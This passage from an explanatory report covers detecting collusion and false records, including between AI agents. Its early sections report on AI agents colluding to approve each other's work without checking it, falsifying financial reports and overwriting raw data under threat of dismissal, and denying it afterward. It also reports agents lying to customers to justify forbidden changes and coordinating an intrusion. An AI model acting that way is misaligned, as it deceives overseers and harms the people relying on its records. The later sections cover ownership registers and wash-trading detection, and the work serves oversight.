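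Cahyono's figures may overstate how persistent the habit is, because he used only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. Persistence may also depend on the task. In a small trial on database searches, with five GPT-6-Luna histories, telling the agents that the reward had ended nearly stopped collusion, which occurred in 1 of 25 episodes.

### Training agents to keep rejecting

Wiping memory removes much of what makes a long-running agent useful, and an operator can't always repair the channel. Luo and colleagues instead changed the agents themselves by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with a higher reward become more likely. Their method, PROVE, rewards a verdict for the evidence behind it:

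| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log arrived, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Log missing | −1 | 0 |

When the log is missing, rejecting earns one point more than accepting whatever the value of p, so nobody has to guess how large a penalty to set. Rejecting everything still isn't the best policy, because when the log is present, a correct verdict earns more than a rejection for lack of evidence. Only the reward used to adjust the model changed, and the agents still saw the original points and the same discouraging feedback during the game.

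The method also assigns this reward call by call. A private note, for example, gets the reward of the agent's next verdict, so training discourages notes that lead to unverified acceptance. The calls an agent makes on its own task get a separate reward for a correct answer. When Luo and colleagues removed this separate reward, the agents solved 80.8% of their tasks after four rounds of training, compared with 86.7% with it.

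Training Qwen3.6-27B took 192 runs of six episodes each. On ten new task sequences of ten episodes each, the share of collusive episodes fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. The trained agents still read repeatedly that their rejections were wrong, but they wrote notes relaxing the rule less often. When they wrote one, they acted on it in the next episode 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training.

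Training only one of the two agents also helps. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted records without consulting the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner did so in 69%. An operator that can't choose the other party's agent can therefore still train its own to check better.

The improvement was smaller when complete logs could be sent. Trained agents accepted in 92.3% of cases once the log arrived, so they had not simply learned to refuse. But acceptances without the complete log still made up 33% of their verdicts, down from 47.5%. Part of the 33% comes from a strict test that counts a log as missing if it arrives in a slightly different format.

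All of these results come from one game and one rule. The method also needs a way to check that the evidence arrived, which the agents can't control. A simple text comparison does this in the game, and Luo and colleagues suggest signed tool outputs for real deployments. Other researchers change the payoffs instead of the model, such as by requiring deposits that colluders forfeit or rewarding agents for reporting a partner.

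### What the approvals were worth

The agents in these games falsely attested that they had checked each other's work. Under the rule, accepting work means that the agent has received the complete log and judged the work from it, and the agents had done neither. But most of the work they approved was correct. In the runs of the untrained Qwen model where the log could not be sent, the agents accepted 145 of 200 pieces of work, and 124 of those were correct. The tasks were real and the agents had done them. These studies are evidence that agents approve work without checking it, but they don't show agents inventing transactions.

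Even so, an overseer could have learned almost nothing from the approvals. The same figures imply that 26 of the 200 pieces of work were wrong and that the agents accepted 21 of them (81%), compared with 124 of the 174 correct ones (71%). With only 26 faulty pieces, the gap may well be due to chance, but there is no sign that approved work was more likely to be correct. For an overseer who already knew that 87% of the work was correct, the other agent's approval was no further reason for confidence.

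The colluding agents didn't answer every question falsely, either. In a further test with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono had an auditor ask each agent whether the complete log had arrived, and warned that an honest "no" would make its partner lose 10 points. The colluding agents had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work in those episodes, but none of them claimed that the log had arrived. The test covered only one model and ten histories, but it suggests a simple check for anyone who holds an approval from an agent, which is to ask the agent what evidence it received and read the reason it gave at the time. That reason is more useful than a database entry that records only "accepted".

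### Whether agents invent entries

There is little direct evidence that agents fabricate financial records, and most of it concerns agents working alone. Accounting tests seem the natural place to look for more. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) describes AccountingBench, in which the research group Penrose Labs had models close a real software company's books using a year of its data. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of human accountants' balances. Later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

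The models had miscategorized transactions, or recorded them before understanding the source data, and then failed to correct the errors. Public Accountant describes accumulated mistakes, with no invented sales or invoices. Newer models are still unreliable at such work. In Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, which covers 160 tasks at ten simulated companies, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the experts' criteria on a typical attempt. Such errors should usually make two separately kept ledgers disagree, so counterparty matching has a fair chance of finding them.

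The strongest evidence of deliberate falsification comes from a simulation. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) put an agent in charge of a company's financial reports for five years. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the last three. The agent was told that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal, and that its work might not be fully monitored. Four models from 2025 were run five times each. All their reports for the profitable years were accurate, so they were able to report correctly. Of the 60 reports for the years with losses, 31 showed a false profit.

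In 23 of those 60 cases the agent also overwrote the company's raw data, so an auditor who checked the false report against that data would be comparing two files written by the same agent. When the researchers later asked about the changes, three of the four models denied them even when shown proof. An agent with something to lose may therefore not give the honest answers seen in Cahyono's audit test.

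The simulation made the temptation about as strong as possible, and five runs per model are too few for precise rates. Tests without a threat of dismissal also found false statements. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports that four models broke a rule in 2% to 13% of runs after reading the fact that should have stopped them, and that 5% to 71% of their reports on those violations were false.

The same study looked at older models in a customer service test. The agents made 227 forbidden changes to customers' accounts or bookings. Before 26% of these, the agent told the customer something untrue that made the change look permitted, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. It did this before none of the 667 permitted changes, which suggests that the false statements were not random errors. An auditor who checked each change against the agent's stated reason would have found that the two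 matched.

Some fabrication has no such obvious purpose. In a banking simulation described in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), GPT-4o, now an old model, could see only a loading screen. It told the customer that a hand-off to a billing module was delayed, but it had made up both the module and the hand-off. If a second agent copied that explanation into its own log, the two logs would agree about an event that never happened.

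A false entry in an agent's log may come from the harness, the software that calls tools for the model and usually writes the log too. *Hearsay* (2026) compares harness logs with a second record kept outside the harness, and finds that the harness had omitted some entries and fabricated others. An investigator who finds an invented tool call should therefore rule out faulty software before accusing the agent, let alone accusing two agents of collusion.

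### Coalitions inside a team of agents

Agents that work in teams can also favour each other. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on shared tasks like those in hospitals, software firms and offices, such as allocating jobs or scheduling meetings. They gave two agents in each team a private channel and measured, for each model, whether the pair did better relative to its teammates than it did when the team had only a public channel.

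Without any instruction to collude, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models. This is weak evidence, because chance would produce 11 or more increases about a third of the time if the private channel had no effect. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 of 19, which is much less likely to happen by chance. Nakamura and colleagues note that a private channel also gives the pair more room to communicate, so any gain might come from better planning rather than secrecy.

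The researchers also had a language model score the messages for signs of collusion. When agents weren't instructed to collude, the score rose by at least one point on a 0-to-5 scale in only two models. The scores poorly predicted which pairs gained an advantage, and some agents planned in their messages to collude but didn't follow through. An overseer should therefore compare what agents wrote with what they did before drawing a conclusion from either.

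In another experiment, closer to the case of false records that agree, the researchers instructed several agents to repeat the same false claim about a colleague, for example that it was away all week. The rest of the team's belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it. The team seems to have treated each repetition as independent confirmation, although all of them came from one instruction. Checking claims against shared information significantly reduced the effect.

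Luo and colleagues also cite an incident from July 2026, in which agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation coordinated an intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without human direction. The incident is good evidence that agents can work together against a check. But no two agents in these studies made up the same sale and entered it in both sets of books. The risk is plausible, since single agents falsify records under pressure and pairs stop checking each other, but none of these studies has shown both behaviors together.

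### How copies of one model make the same mistake

Two agents that run on the same model can also agree on something false without exchanging messages. Suppose the merchant and the builder both use copies of one model to read delivery notes. One note in ten has a smudge that makes "38" look like "40", and the model misreads it every time. Both copies record the same wrong number on the same notes, so matching their records finds no discrepancy.

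If the two agents instead made random errors on 10% of the notes, both would be wrong on only 1%, and they would rarely write the same wrong number. Matching would then find almost every error. Real copies fall between these two cases, because models usually answer with some randomness. If each copy has a 90% chance of writing "40" for a smudged note, both will write it 81% of the time.

Even different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Two closely related models from Meta did so 97% of the time. The study did not test copies of one model, but copies should share wrong answers at least as often as close relatives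 do.

Giving the second agent a different model helps, but only to a degree. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies also share errors, and that more accurate models share more of them. The amount of overlap varies widely between pairs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to difficult science questions that at least one of them gets wrong. In four example pairs, the figure ranged from about 2% to 47%.

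Shared errors also weaken a check that an agent carries out properly. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, and the graders marked wrong answers as right when they would have made the same mistake themselves. As a result, they overrated models weaker than themselves, and sometimes overrated those from their own company the most. In the peer-verification game, even an agent that received the complete log and read every line could approve a bug that it would have missed in its own work.

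An investigator who suspects a shared error can test for it by giving the original delivery note to several fresh copies of the model, with no memory and no contact with each other. If they all read "40", the two agents didn't need to coordinate to write "40". If they read "38", a shared misreading is a poor explanation, and the investigator should look at the two agents' memories and what they sent each other. The test can't clear anyone completely, because two operators who wanted a false "40" in both books could have chosen a smudged note on purpose.

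## Establishing who controls each side

Matching records prove little if one person wrote both, so an overseer should find out who controls each side before studying the records in detail. The simplest way to start is to ask each side, though the answers are easy to falsify. The overseer can then compare the answers with an ownership register, and finally look for things the two sides share, such as a bank account or a signing key. These are harder to hide, but an investigator can easily read too much into them.

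### Declared owners

If the overseer doubts the timber merchant's sale to the builder, each company should name its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) explains the definition in an EU regulation that takes full effect in 2027. Anyone who holds 25% or more of a company generally counts. So does anyone who can impose decisions on it in some other way, even without owning a share.

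Suppose Marta owns 60% of a holding company, which owns all of the builder and 30% of the merchant. Her indirect share of the merchant is only 18%, but she is still a beneficial owner under the regulation because she controls a company that holds more than 25%. If the holding company had only 20% of the merchant, she would not meet the ownership test, though she might still control the merchant, for example as its only lender. The overseer should therefore also ask about smaller shareholders, directors, large lenders and anyone who can make payments from each company's bank account.

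A shared owner doesn't prove common control, either. Someone with 25% of both companies may have no say in how they keep their books.

### What ownership registers cover in 2026

In the EU, companies report their own owners to a central register. If the register matches what a company told the overseer, the company may have given the same answer twice. The entry still has some value, because the company probably made it before anyone suspected the transaction, and a mismatch would need explaining. Some countries also require evidence. Belgium requires companies to upload documents such as an extract from the share register, although outsiders who consult the central register cannot see them, according to ALTIUS's *Can Anyone Access The UBO Register?* (2026).

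In the United States, an overseer can no longer rely on a federal register to identify the owners of domestic companies. From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required many companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. FinCEN exempted domestic companies in an interim rule of 26 March 2025 and made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026 (Weber and Issar, 2026, *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*). FinCEN will also delete the information US persons had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

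Some foreign companies that register to do business in the US must still report their foreign owners to FinCEN, but not their American ones. If an American owns both a Delaware merchant and a foreign builder, neither company has to name that owner.

EU countries have kept their beneficial ownership registers but closed them to the general public. A 2018 EU law had opened them to everyone, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down public access in 2022 on privacy grounds. Under the current directive, public authorities have direct access, and banks, auditors and some other professions can use the registers to check their customers. Anyone else must show a legitimate interest in preventing money laundering or terrorist financing. Mondaq's *AMLD6 And Beneficial Ownership Central Registers* gives 10 July 2026 as the deadline for countries to adopt these rules.

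In 2025 Ireland refused a test request for access to its beneficial ownership register from the campaign group Transparency International, according to Transparency International Ireland's *TI tested access to beneficial ownership registers in 14 EU countries* (2025). Irish rules now presume that journalists, civil society groups and anyone likely to do business with a company have a legitimate interest, provided they are acting to prevent money laundering or terrorist financing. They still have to apply for a certificate, according to Mondaq's *Ireland Implements New Rules Regarding Third-Party Access To Beneficial Ownership Registers*. Since 10 November 2026, EU registrars have had 12 working days to answer such requests and can extend this by another 12, so a first check could take almost five weeks.

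These conditions may exclude some overseers who need the information. The manager of an online marketplace may suspect two sellers of faking volume without suspecting any money laundering. An auditor can look up its own client, but that right may not extend to the client's trading partners. For those who do get access, the EU registers also show past owners, including those of companies that dissolved within the previous five years, which is useful against ghost firms.

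The court has continued to limit public access. In September 2026 it ruled against a Latvian law that put data on all shareholders of public limited companies publicly online, according to Mondaq's *CJEU Clarifies The Limits Of Public Access To Shareholder Information*. Offshore registers have also moved towards legitimate-interest access, in their case by becoming more open. The British Virgin Islands never opened its register to the public, but it began accepting legitimate-interest requests in April 2026. It uses a lower ownership threshold of 10%, according to Mondaq's *Beneficial Ownership Information In The British Virgin Islands, Including Legitimate Interest Access*.

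### From shared attributes to clusters

Even a complete register lists only the person named on the papers, who may be a cousin of the person in control, so the overseer also needs to look at how people run the accounts. Two accounts may send their earnings to one bank account, or someone may log in to both from one device. A shared signing key is usually the strongest evidence of common control, because whoever holds it can act for both accounts. A shared street address is much weaker evidence, since a firm that sets up companies for clients may register thousands of them at its own office.

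Take six accounts on a marketplace where AI agents hire each other. Each has a different declared owner.

| Account | Declared owner | First funds came from | Earnings go to | Signing key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana | Wallet W | Bank account 1 | Key 1 |
| B | Ben | Wallet W | Bank account 2 | Key 2 |
| C | Carla | Exchange X | Bank account 2 | Key 3 |
| D | Dev | Exchange X | Bank account 3 | Key 3 |
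| E | Eva | Exchange X | Bank account 4 | Key 4 |
| F | Finn | Exchange X | Bank account 5 | Key 5 |

The investigator starts with each of the six accounts in its own group and merges two groups whenever an account in one shares a telling attribute with an account in the other. Leaving the exchange aside for now, wallet W links A to B, bank account 2 links B to C, and key 3 links C to D. A, B, C and D therefore form one cluster, and E and F each remain alone. If A and D report a job to each other and their records match, the investigator has reason to doubt the match, even though A and D share no attribute.

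A chain like this is weaker than any of its links. If each of the three links has a 90% chance of reflecting common control, and the chances are independent, the chance that all three do is only 73%. Bank account 2 might belong to a bookkeeper who collects payments for several clients. Without that link, the cluster splits into A with B and C with D, and the case against the job between A and D fails. Removing each link in turn therefore helps show which connections remain without it.

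On a public blockchain, anyone can see where a wallet's first funds came from. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, used this to study x402, a protocol through which AI agents pay for online services. They counted wallets as one operator if they had the same funder or if their addresses ended in the same improbable characters, which suggests that someone generated them as a batch. On the main blockchain they studied, the top 112 wallets made half of the payments, but after this grouping, the top three operators accounted for half.

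Unlikely matches happen by chance in a large population. Addresses on that blockchain use 16 possible characters, so two random addresses have about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of sharing their last six characters. But half a million wallets form about 125 billion pairs, so about 7,450 pairs would match by accident. One such pair is therefore weak evidence of common control, but fifty wallets with the same ending would be very hard to explain by chance.

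### How an exchange can merge strangers

The investigator gets a cluster of four only by ignoring exchange X. Treating X as a shared funder, like wallet W, would link C, D, E and F and put all six accounts in one cluster. But Eva and Finn may never have heard of the others; they just bought their first tokens on the same large exchange.

Suppose an overseer examines 10,000 pairs of accounts with matching records, and one operator controls both sides in 1,000 of them. Comparing the accounts' attributes correctly identifies 700 of these pairs, but also wrongly links 90 (1%) of the 9,000 pairs with separate operators. About 89% of the 790 flagged pairs are therefore correct.

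If exchange X supplied the first funds of 30% of all accounts, two unrelated accounts would share it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Counting the exchange as a link would raise the false alarm rate, the share of separate pairs that the test wrongly flags, from 1% to about 10%. The overseer would accuse around 900 innocent pairs, when only 1,000 pairs are guilty. Merging these links into clusters would make the problem worse, because it would put every customer of the exchange in a single group.

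Ling and colleagues avoid this by counting a funder as a link between wallets only if nearly all the wallets it funds belong to one operator's group. They never count exchanges, services that move tokens between blockchains, or other busy shared addresses as links. Their data include a useful test of the rule. Three wallets that mostly paid themselves had received their first funds from two exchanges, Binance and Gate, and the rule did not merge them with the exchanges' other customers.

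Custodians are harder to deal with than exchanges because a custodian holds wallets for many customers' agents and tops them up from one treasury. From outside, this looks like one operator funding its own accounts. Ling and colleagues therefore say that shared funding alone never proves single control, and look for independent evidence, such as a group of wallets that mostly began paying on the same day.

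Excluding an exchange from the analysis can also miss common control, because an operator can fund each of its accounts separately from the same exchange and leave no visible link. Eva and Finn could still be one person. The exchange may know, since it normally checks its customers' identities, and an investigator with legal powers can ask it which customer made each withdrawal.

### What an agent's identifier has to establish

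Agents often identify themselves with a signing key. A valid signature shows that a message came from someone who holds the key, but anyone can easily create more keys, so two keys can belong to one operator. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that key authentication guarantees neither the operator's identity nor the agent's code. It proposes tying each agent to its operator with a biometric check and to its program with a cryptographic proof. To detect common control, an overseer mainly needs the tie to the operator.

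A fingerprint of the underlying model is even less useful for establishing who controls an agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls it a partial identifier, because all agents that use the same release of a model share it. When merging accounts, an investigator should exclude links based on a popular model, just as they would exclude links through a large exchange.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one running agent. The ID contains a unique identifier and other information, such as a record of past incidents. It can also link an agent to the agent that created it. In one hypothetical case in the paper, a user's agent creates several sub-agents, possibly at different AI companies, to make scam calls. Each sub-agent's ID points back to the original agent, so the police can trace the user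 with the companies' help. The same links could reveal that one agent had created both the buyer and the seller in a transaction.

A recipient can trust such an ID only if nobody altered it in transit, the claimed author issued it, and it belongs to the agent that presents it. Existing technology such as digital signatures can help with all three. But the recipient also has to trust the author, and Chan and colleagues leave that problem open. An operator that runs its own agents could issue IDs for a buyer and a seller and leave out the link between them.

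Chan and colleagues note that users can also get around the system by lending an ID to someone else, or by copying an earlier agent's inputs into a new one by hand, which breaks the link between the two. The basic version they suggest for AI companies does not name the user, and they think naming users may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings. An overseer would then have to ask the AI company whether two agents belong to the same customer, and an operator could evade this check by using two companies.

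*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the proposal for binding agents to legal identities, discusses how to do so without publishing anyone's name. One suggestion is a credential that reveals only that some real person is responsible for the agent. This is not enough to establish separate control, because the same person could be behind two agents that both have the credential. The proposal also considers a trusted intermediary that holds the identities, which would be more useful because it could tell an overseer whether two agents have the same operator without giving the name.

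Standards bodies have so far mostly treated agents as running software rather than users, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field. One standard, SPIFFE, gives an agent a certificate that names the domain it runs in, but one owner can have several domains. The survey also describes AIMS, a framework whose credentials bind an agent to the person or organisation that owns it. It is unclear how many operators used such credentials by late 2026, so an overseer can't count on finding them. Ling and colleagues call x402 the most widely deployed protocol for agent payments, but its public records do not show who controls a payment.

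### One party posing as many

Requiring every agent in a marketplace to register doesn't help if anyone can register as often as they like. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. In the standard analysis, *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft showed that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under assumptions about participants' resources and coordination that are unrealistic for large systems.

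Without such an authority, the system can only test whether newcomers are separate by making each of them do something that uses up resources, such as solving a computing puzzle. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can solve ρ puzzles (rounded down) in the same time and pose as that many participants. For example, an attacker with 50 times the computing power can pose as 50 agents.

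Even this limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. If the puzzle takes an ordinary laptop an hour and registration stays open all year, one laptop can register 8,760 agents in a year. Douceur also considered letting existing members vouch for new ones. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, an operator that already has three accounts can admit as many more as it wants.

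On a marketplace with open registration, the number of accounts is no evidence of the number of operators. A registration fee helps somewhat, but at $50 per account, ten agents cost $500, which is worth paying if a false job they confirm brings in more. A central authority can do better, but only if it traces accounts to people. If it accepts any registered company as a separate identity, an operator can set up more companies.

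### Separate operators who agree to lie

Finding one operator on both sides doesn't prove that the transaction is false, since a builder can really buy boards from a merchant with the same owner. The overseer then has to look elsewhere for proof of delivery. The finding matters more for a suspected wash trade, because common ownership is part of the definition of a wash trade.

Finding no link is weaker evidence than finding one. In the constructed calculation, the attribute test with the exchange held out clears 9,210 pairs, but one operator controls both sides in 300 of them (3.3%). The operators behind those 300 pairs are likely to include the most careful ones, who use separate banks and devices.

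Even a perfect test of control would miss collusion between separate operators. A builder that buys a fictitious invoice from a ghost firm with a different owner passes every check described here, as does a trader who pays an outsider to take the other side of a trade. In both cases, the two parties have different names, bank accounts and keys because they are separately controlled. Only evidence about the transaction itself, or a participant who discloses the agreement, can expose the collusion.

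## Tracing whether money leaves the group

A real customer's money comes from outside the seller's circle and stays with the seller or goes to its suppliers. Colluders who invent a sale usually want their money back, even if they have separate names, banks and keys. An overseer can therefore follow the payments beyond the two parties and check whether any money ends up with an outsider. Ling and colleagues call this criterion economic substance and use it as the main test in their study of payments between AI agents.

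### A loop of three firms

Suppose A invoices B for 100,000, B invoices C for 101,000, and C invoices A for 102,000. Both parties record each invoice, and the buyer pays it by bank transfer. Counterparty matching matches all three invoices, and the firms report a combined turnover of 303,000.

| Firm | Receives | Pays | Net position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 102,000 | −2,000 |
| B | 101,000 | 100,000 | +1,000 |
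| C | 102,000 | 101,000 | +1,000 |
| All three | 303,000 | 303,000 | 0 |

A needs 102,000 in its account to start. It pays C, C pays B and B pays A, perhaps all in one afternoon, and A then has 100,000 back. Ten rounds would produce a turnover of more than 3 million and require only slightly more starting cash than one round. A loses 2,000 to B and C in each round, which doesn't matter if all three have the same owner.

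VAT doesn't discourage the loop. At 19%, B and C each owe 190 more on their sales than they deduct on their purchases, while A deducts 380 more than it owes. The group pays no net VAT, provided the tax office lets A use its extra deduction.

No single firm's bank statement shows the circle. A's statement lists a payment from B and a payment to C, which looks like ordinary trade. The overseer has to combine all three firms' payments and add up the money that enters or leaves the group. Here the total is zero, because no outside customer paid these firms and they paid no outside supplier.

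Honest firms can also pay each other in a circle. A timber merchant may supply a builder who repairs the office of an accountant who keeps the merchant's books. But these firms would also have other customers and pay wages, and their bills to each other would rarely come to almost the same amount. The loop is suspicious because the payments nearly cancel out and the firms do no other business.

Money that leaves the group doesn't prove that a sale was real. A builder who buys a fake invoice for boards from a ghost firm pays a fee to an outsider but gets no boards. Incoming money can mislead too. In the HPS case, the borrower allegedly used new loans to pay its invented invoices, so an overseer should check where the payer got the money as well as where the recipient sent it.

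### Searching a ledger for circles

An investigator who already suspects A, B and C can do this arithmetic by hand. On an exchange with a million accounts, software has to find the suspicious groups first. Victor and Weintraud (2021), in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, developed a way to find such groups on two early exchanges, IDEX and EtherDelta.

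Their program treats each account as a point and each sale as an arrow from seller to buyer. It looks for strongly connected components, which are sets of accounts where you can follow the arrows from any account to any other. A, B and C form one, because A sells to B, B to C and C to A. A household that only buys boards doesn't belong to one, because no arrow leads away from it.

Busy honest traders also form such sets, so the program narrows the search. It removes one sale from every arrow and searches again, repeating this until no sales remain, and keeps the sets that recur unusually often. Within each set, it then looks for a batch of trades in a limited period that leaves every account with what it held before, to within 1% of the average trade.

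The average invoice in the three-firm loop is 101,000, so the 1% allowance is 1,010. B's and C's gains of 1,000 fall within it, but A's loss of 2,000 does not, so the same rule would miss this loop. Doubling the allowance would catch it, but the firms could then raise their markup, and a wider allowance also flags more honest traders.

Victor and Weintraud describe their result as a lower bound. The search fails if part of the circle runs through a channel missing from the data, such as cash. It can also fail if an outsider takes one of the group's orders, because this breaks the circle.

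### Scoring accounts by their trading partners

In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) developed a method that doesn't need a complete circle. They applied it to Polymarket, a prediction market where users trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Their data cover 29 billion shares, worth $15.5 billion, traded between November 2022 and October 2025.

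Polymarket charged no trading fees and did not check identities, and many users hoped for free tokens as a reward for past trading. In one case, a wallet bought 95 shares from an outsider for about $94. Sixteen wallets then passed the shares along in a chain of 985 trades, and the last one sold them to outsiders a day later. The chain created about $92,000 of apparent trading.

The method gives each wallet an initial score between 0 and 1. This is the share of its trading in markets where it closed a position at least once, meaning that it reduced its holding by at least 99.5%. Wash traders do this all the time to reuse their money, but so do many honest traders. The program therefore updates each score repeatedly, using the scores of the wallet's trading partners:

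new score = ½ × (initial score + partners' average score, weighted by volume).

Two colluding wallets that close every position and trade only with each other start with a score of 1 and keep it. An honest dealer may also close every position, but trade only with customers who buy and hold and who trade with no one else. The dealer then starts at 1 and the customers at 0. If d is the dealer's final score and c is the customers', then d = ½(1 + c) and c = ½d, so the dealer ends at ⅔ and the customers at ⅓.

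The program flags a trade if both wallets score above a cut-off. For each market, it picks the cut-off between 0.8 and 0.99 at which the suspected wallets trade least with everyone else. If more than 10% of the suspected wallets' trading is with others at every cut-off in that range, it flags nothing in that market.

Sirolly and colleagues flag 24.2% of all shares ever traded on Polymarket as likely wash trading. The weekly figure peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025, and rose back to about 20% in early October. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election, users traded 326.5 million shares for a total of $2.6 million, or less than one cent per share, and their program flagged 98.5% of that volume. Polymarket displayed share counts with a dollar sign, so a trader could look very active while spending little.

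### What the Polymarket searches found and missed

Direct transfers between wallets provide separate evidence that some of these flags are right. Sirolly and colleagues traced the capital of 1,028 wallets to one wallet named "fengchu", which had sent about $5,000 to each of six others within four hours. The 1,028 wallets traded $407 million and lost a total of $511. In one week of autumn 2024, they accounted for 70% of the dollar volume in sports markets. The program hadn't used the transfers, but it flagged 99.9% of the trading inside this group.

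Sirolly and colleagues also ran a slightly adapted version of Victor and Weintraud's circle search on the same data. It found only 26.5% of the volume that the scoring method had flagged, while the scoring method found 80.5% of the volume that the circle search had flagged. Part of the gap may come from the adaptation, which divided the data into one-hour windows and so split slower circles across windows. The results for five suspected groups show that much depends on the operator's technique.

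| Group | Wallets | Shares traded | Group's profit | Flagged by scoring | Flagged by circle search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zhongxin | 492 | 517.1 million | −$166 | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Fantasy | 514 | 109.2 million | +$1,347 | 94.4% | 5.7% |
| Lander | 109,142 | 932.7 million | −$64,160 | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | 81.9 million | +$1,469 | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| monasa | 1,816 | 21.1 million | −$2,419 | 0.0% | 30.0% |

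*Share of each group's internal trading that each method flagged, from Sirolly and colleagues' results.*

The scoring method missed the monasa group, whose central wallet always kept a reserve of about 3,000 shares while it traded with the others. It sold 12,000 shares and bought them back 280 times, then sold everything to outsiders over nine days. Sirolly and colleagues warn that wash traders could evade their method by holding such a reserve until the market's outcome is known. In the TwoTrade group, most wallets traded only twice, as part of a triangle. Some triangles failed to close, which left wallets holding shares. Those wallets had an initial score of 0, which pulled their partners' scores below the cut-off.

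The high percentages in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers found many of the groups by adding wallets that traded almost exclusively with existing members, and the scoring method looks for the same pattern. The fengchu transfers are better evidence.

The 24.2% could also be too low. The program flagged nothing in the three largest markets, which were about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, because the suspected wallets there traded too much with other wallets at every cut-off. Chaos Labs, a research firm, had earlier concluded that about a third of the trading in the presidential election market was probably wash trading. Nobody has a list of true wash trades to check either estimate against.

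### Quicker rules

Simpler rules look only at each pair of accounts. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) flags a Polymarket trade if one wallet is on both sides, or if two wallets trade with each other and then trade again in the same market within about four minutes, with the other wallet posting the offer the second time. Across 600 markets over 28 days in early 2026, the median market had 0.97% of its trades flagged, and the highest had 22.2%.

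Dubach calls this a lower bound, because the rule can't detect a triangle or a slow return. It would miss the three-firm loop, since no two firms swap roles. But two busy honest traders could swap roles within four minutes by chance, so a few of the flagged trades may be innocent.

The 0.97% and 24.2% figures for Polymarket are compatible. They come from different periods and methods, and the 0.97% is a median, which describes the typical market rather than the total. Sirolly and colleagues flagged trades in fewer than 10% of markets, so their median market had none. An overseer who looked only at the typical market would miss the suspicious volume, which was concentrated in a minority of markets.

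Another quick rule checks whether an account trades with very few others. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, score each wallet by squaring the share of its trading done with each partner and adding the squares. They exclude purchases by wallets that score 0.5 or more. A wallet that splits its trading equally between two partners scores 0.5.

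The rule excluded 17.7% of Polymarket wallets but only 3.9% of the money paid. Many of these wallets could be innocent, because a wallet that has made only one trade has one partner and scores 1. If eleven colluding wallets each traded equally with the other ten, each would score only 0.1 and pass. The rule may be good enough for cleaning data, which is how Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe use it, but it is a poor basis for accusing anyone.

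### Sorting 136.7 million agent payments

AI agents that use the x402 protocol pay in a digital dollar called USDC. Between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, Ling and colleagues counted 136,708,672 x402 payments worth $44.1 million on the blockchain Base. People in the industry have treated counts of this size as proof that AI agents now have their own economy.

An agent that requests a paid service receives a bill and signs an authorisation to pay it. A company called a facilitator then submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee (gas). The blockchain lists the facilitator's account as the sender, so anyone who relied on that field would mistake the facilitator for the payer.

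Ling and colleagues therefore identify the payer from the signature, the recipient from the money transfer, and the relayer from the account that submitted the transaction. They find 491,587 payers, 116,781 recipients and 129 relayer accounts belonging to 30 facilitators. They leave the relayers out of the payment graph for the same reason they never link wallets through an exchange.

Blockchain records don't label payments as x402, so Ling and colleagues count only signed transfers of the right technical type that a known facilitator submitted. Without the facilitator list, the total would be $772 million. Counting every USDC transfer from any account that had ever relayed such a payment would give $42.3 billion, almost a thousand times their $44.1 million.

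They then trace the money in both directions, back to the wallet that funded the payer and forward to wherever the recipient sent the money it received. They rely on this more than on timing or amounts, because honest agents also make regular, identical payments. They group wallets into clusters by their funding and addresses, then sort each payment into one of three classes.

| Class | What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
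|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the payment belongs to a completely closed loop | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one cluster, but some of the cluster's money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer belongs to no known cluster | 15.02% | 29.09% |

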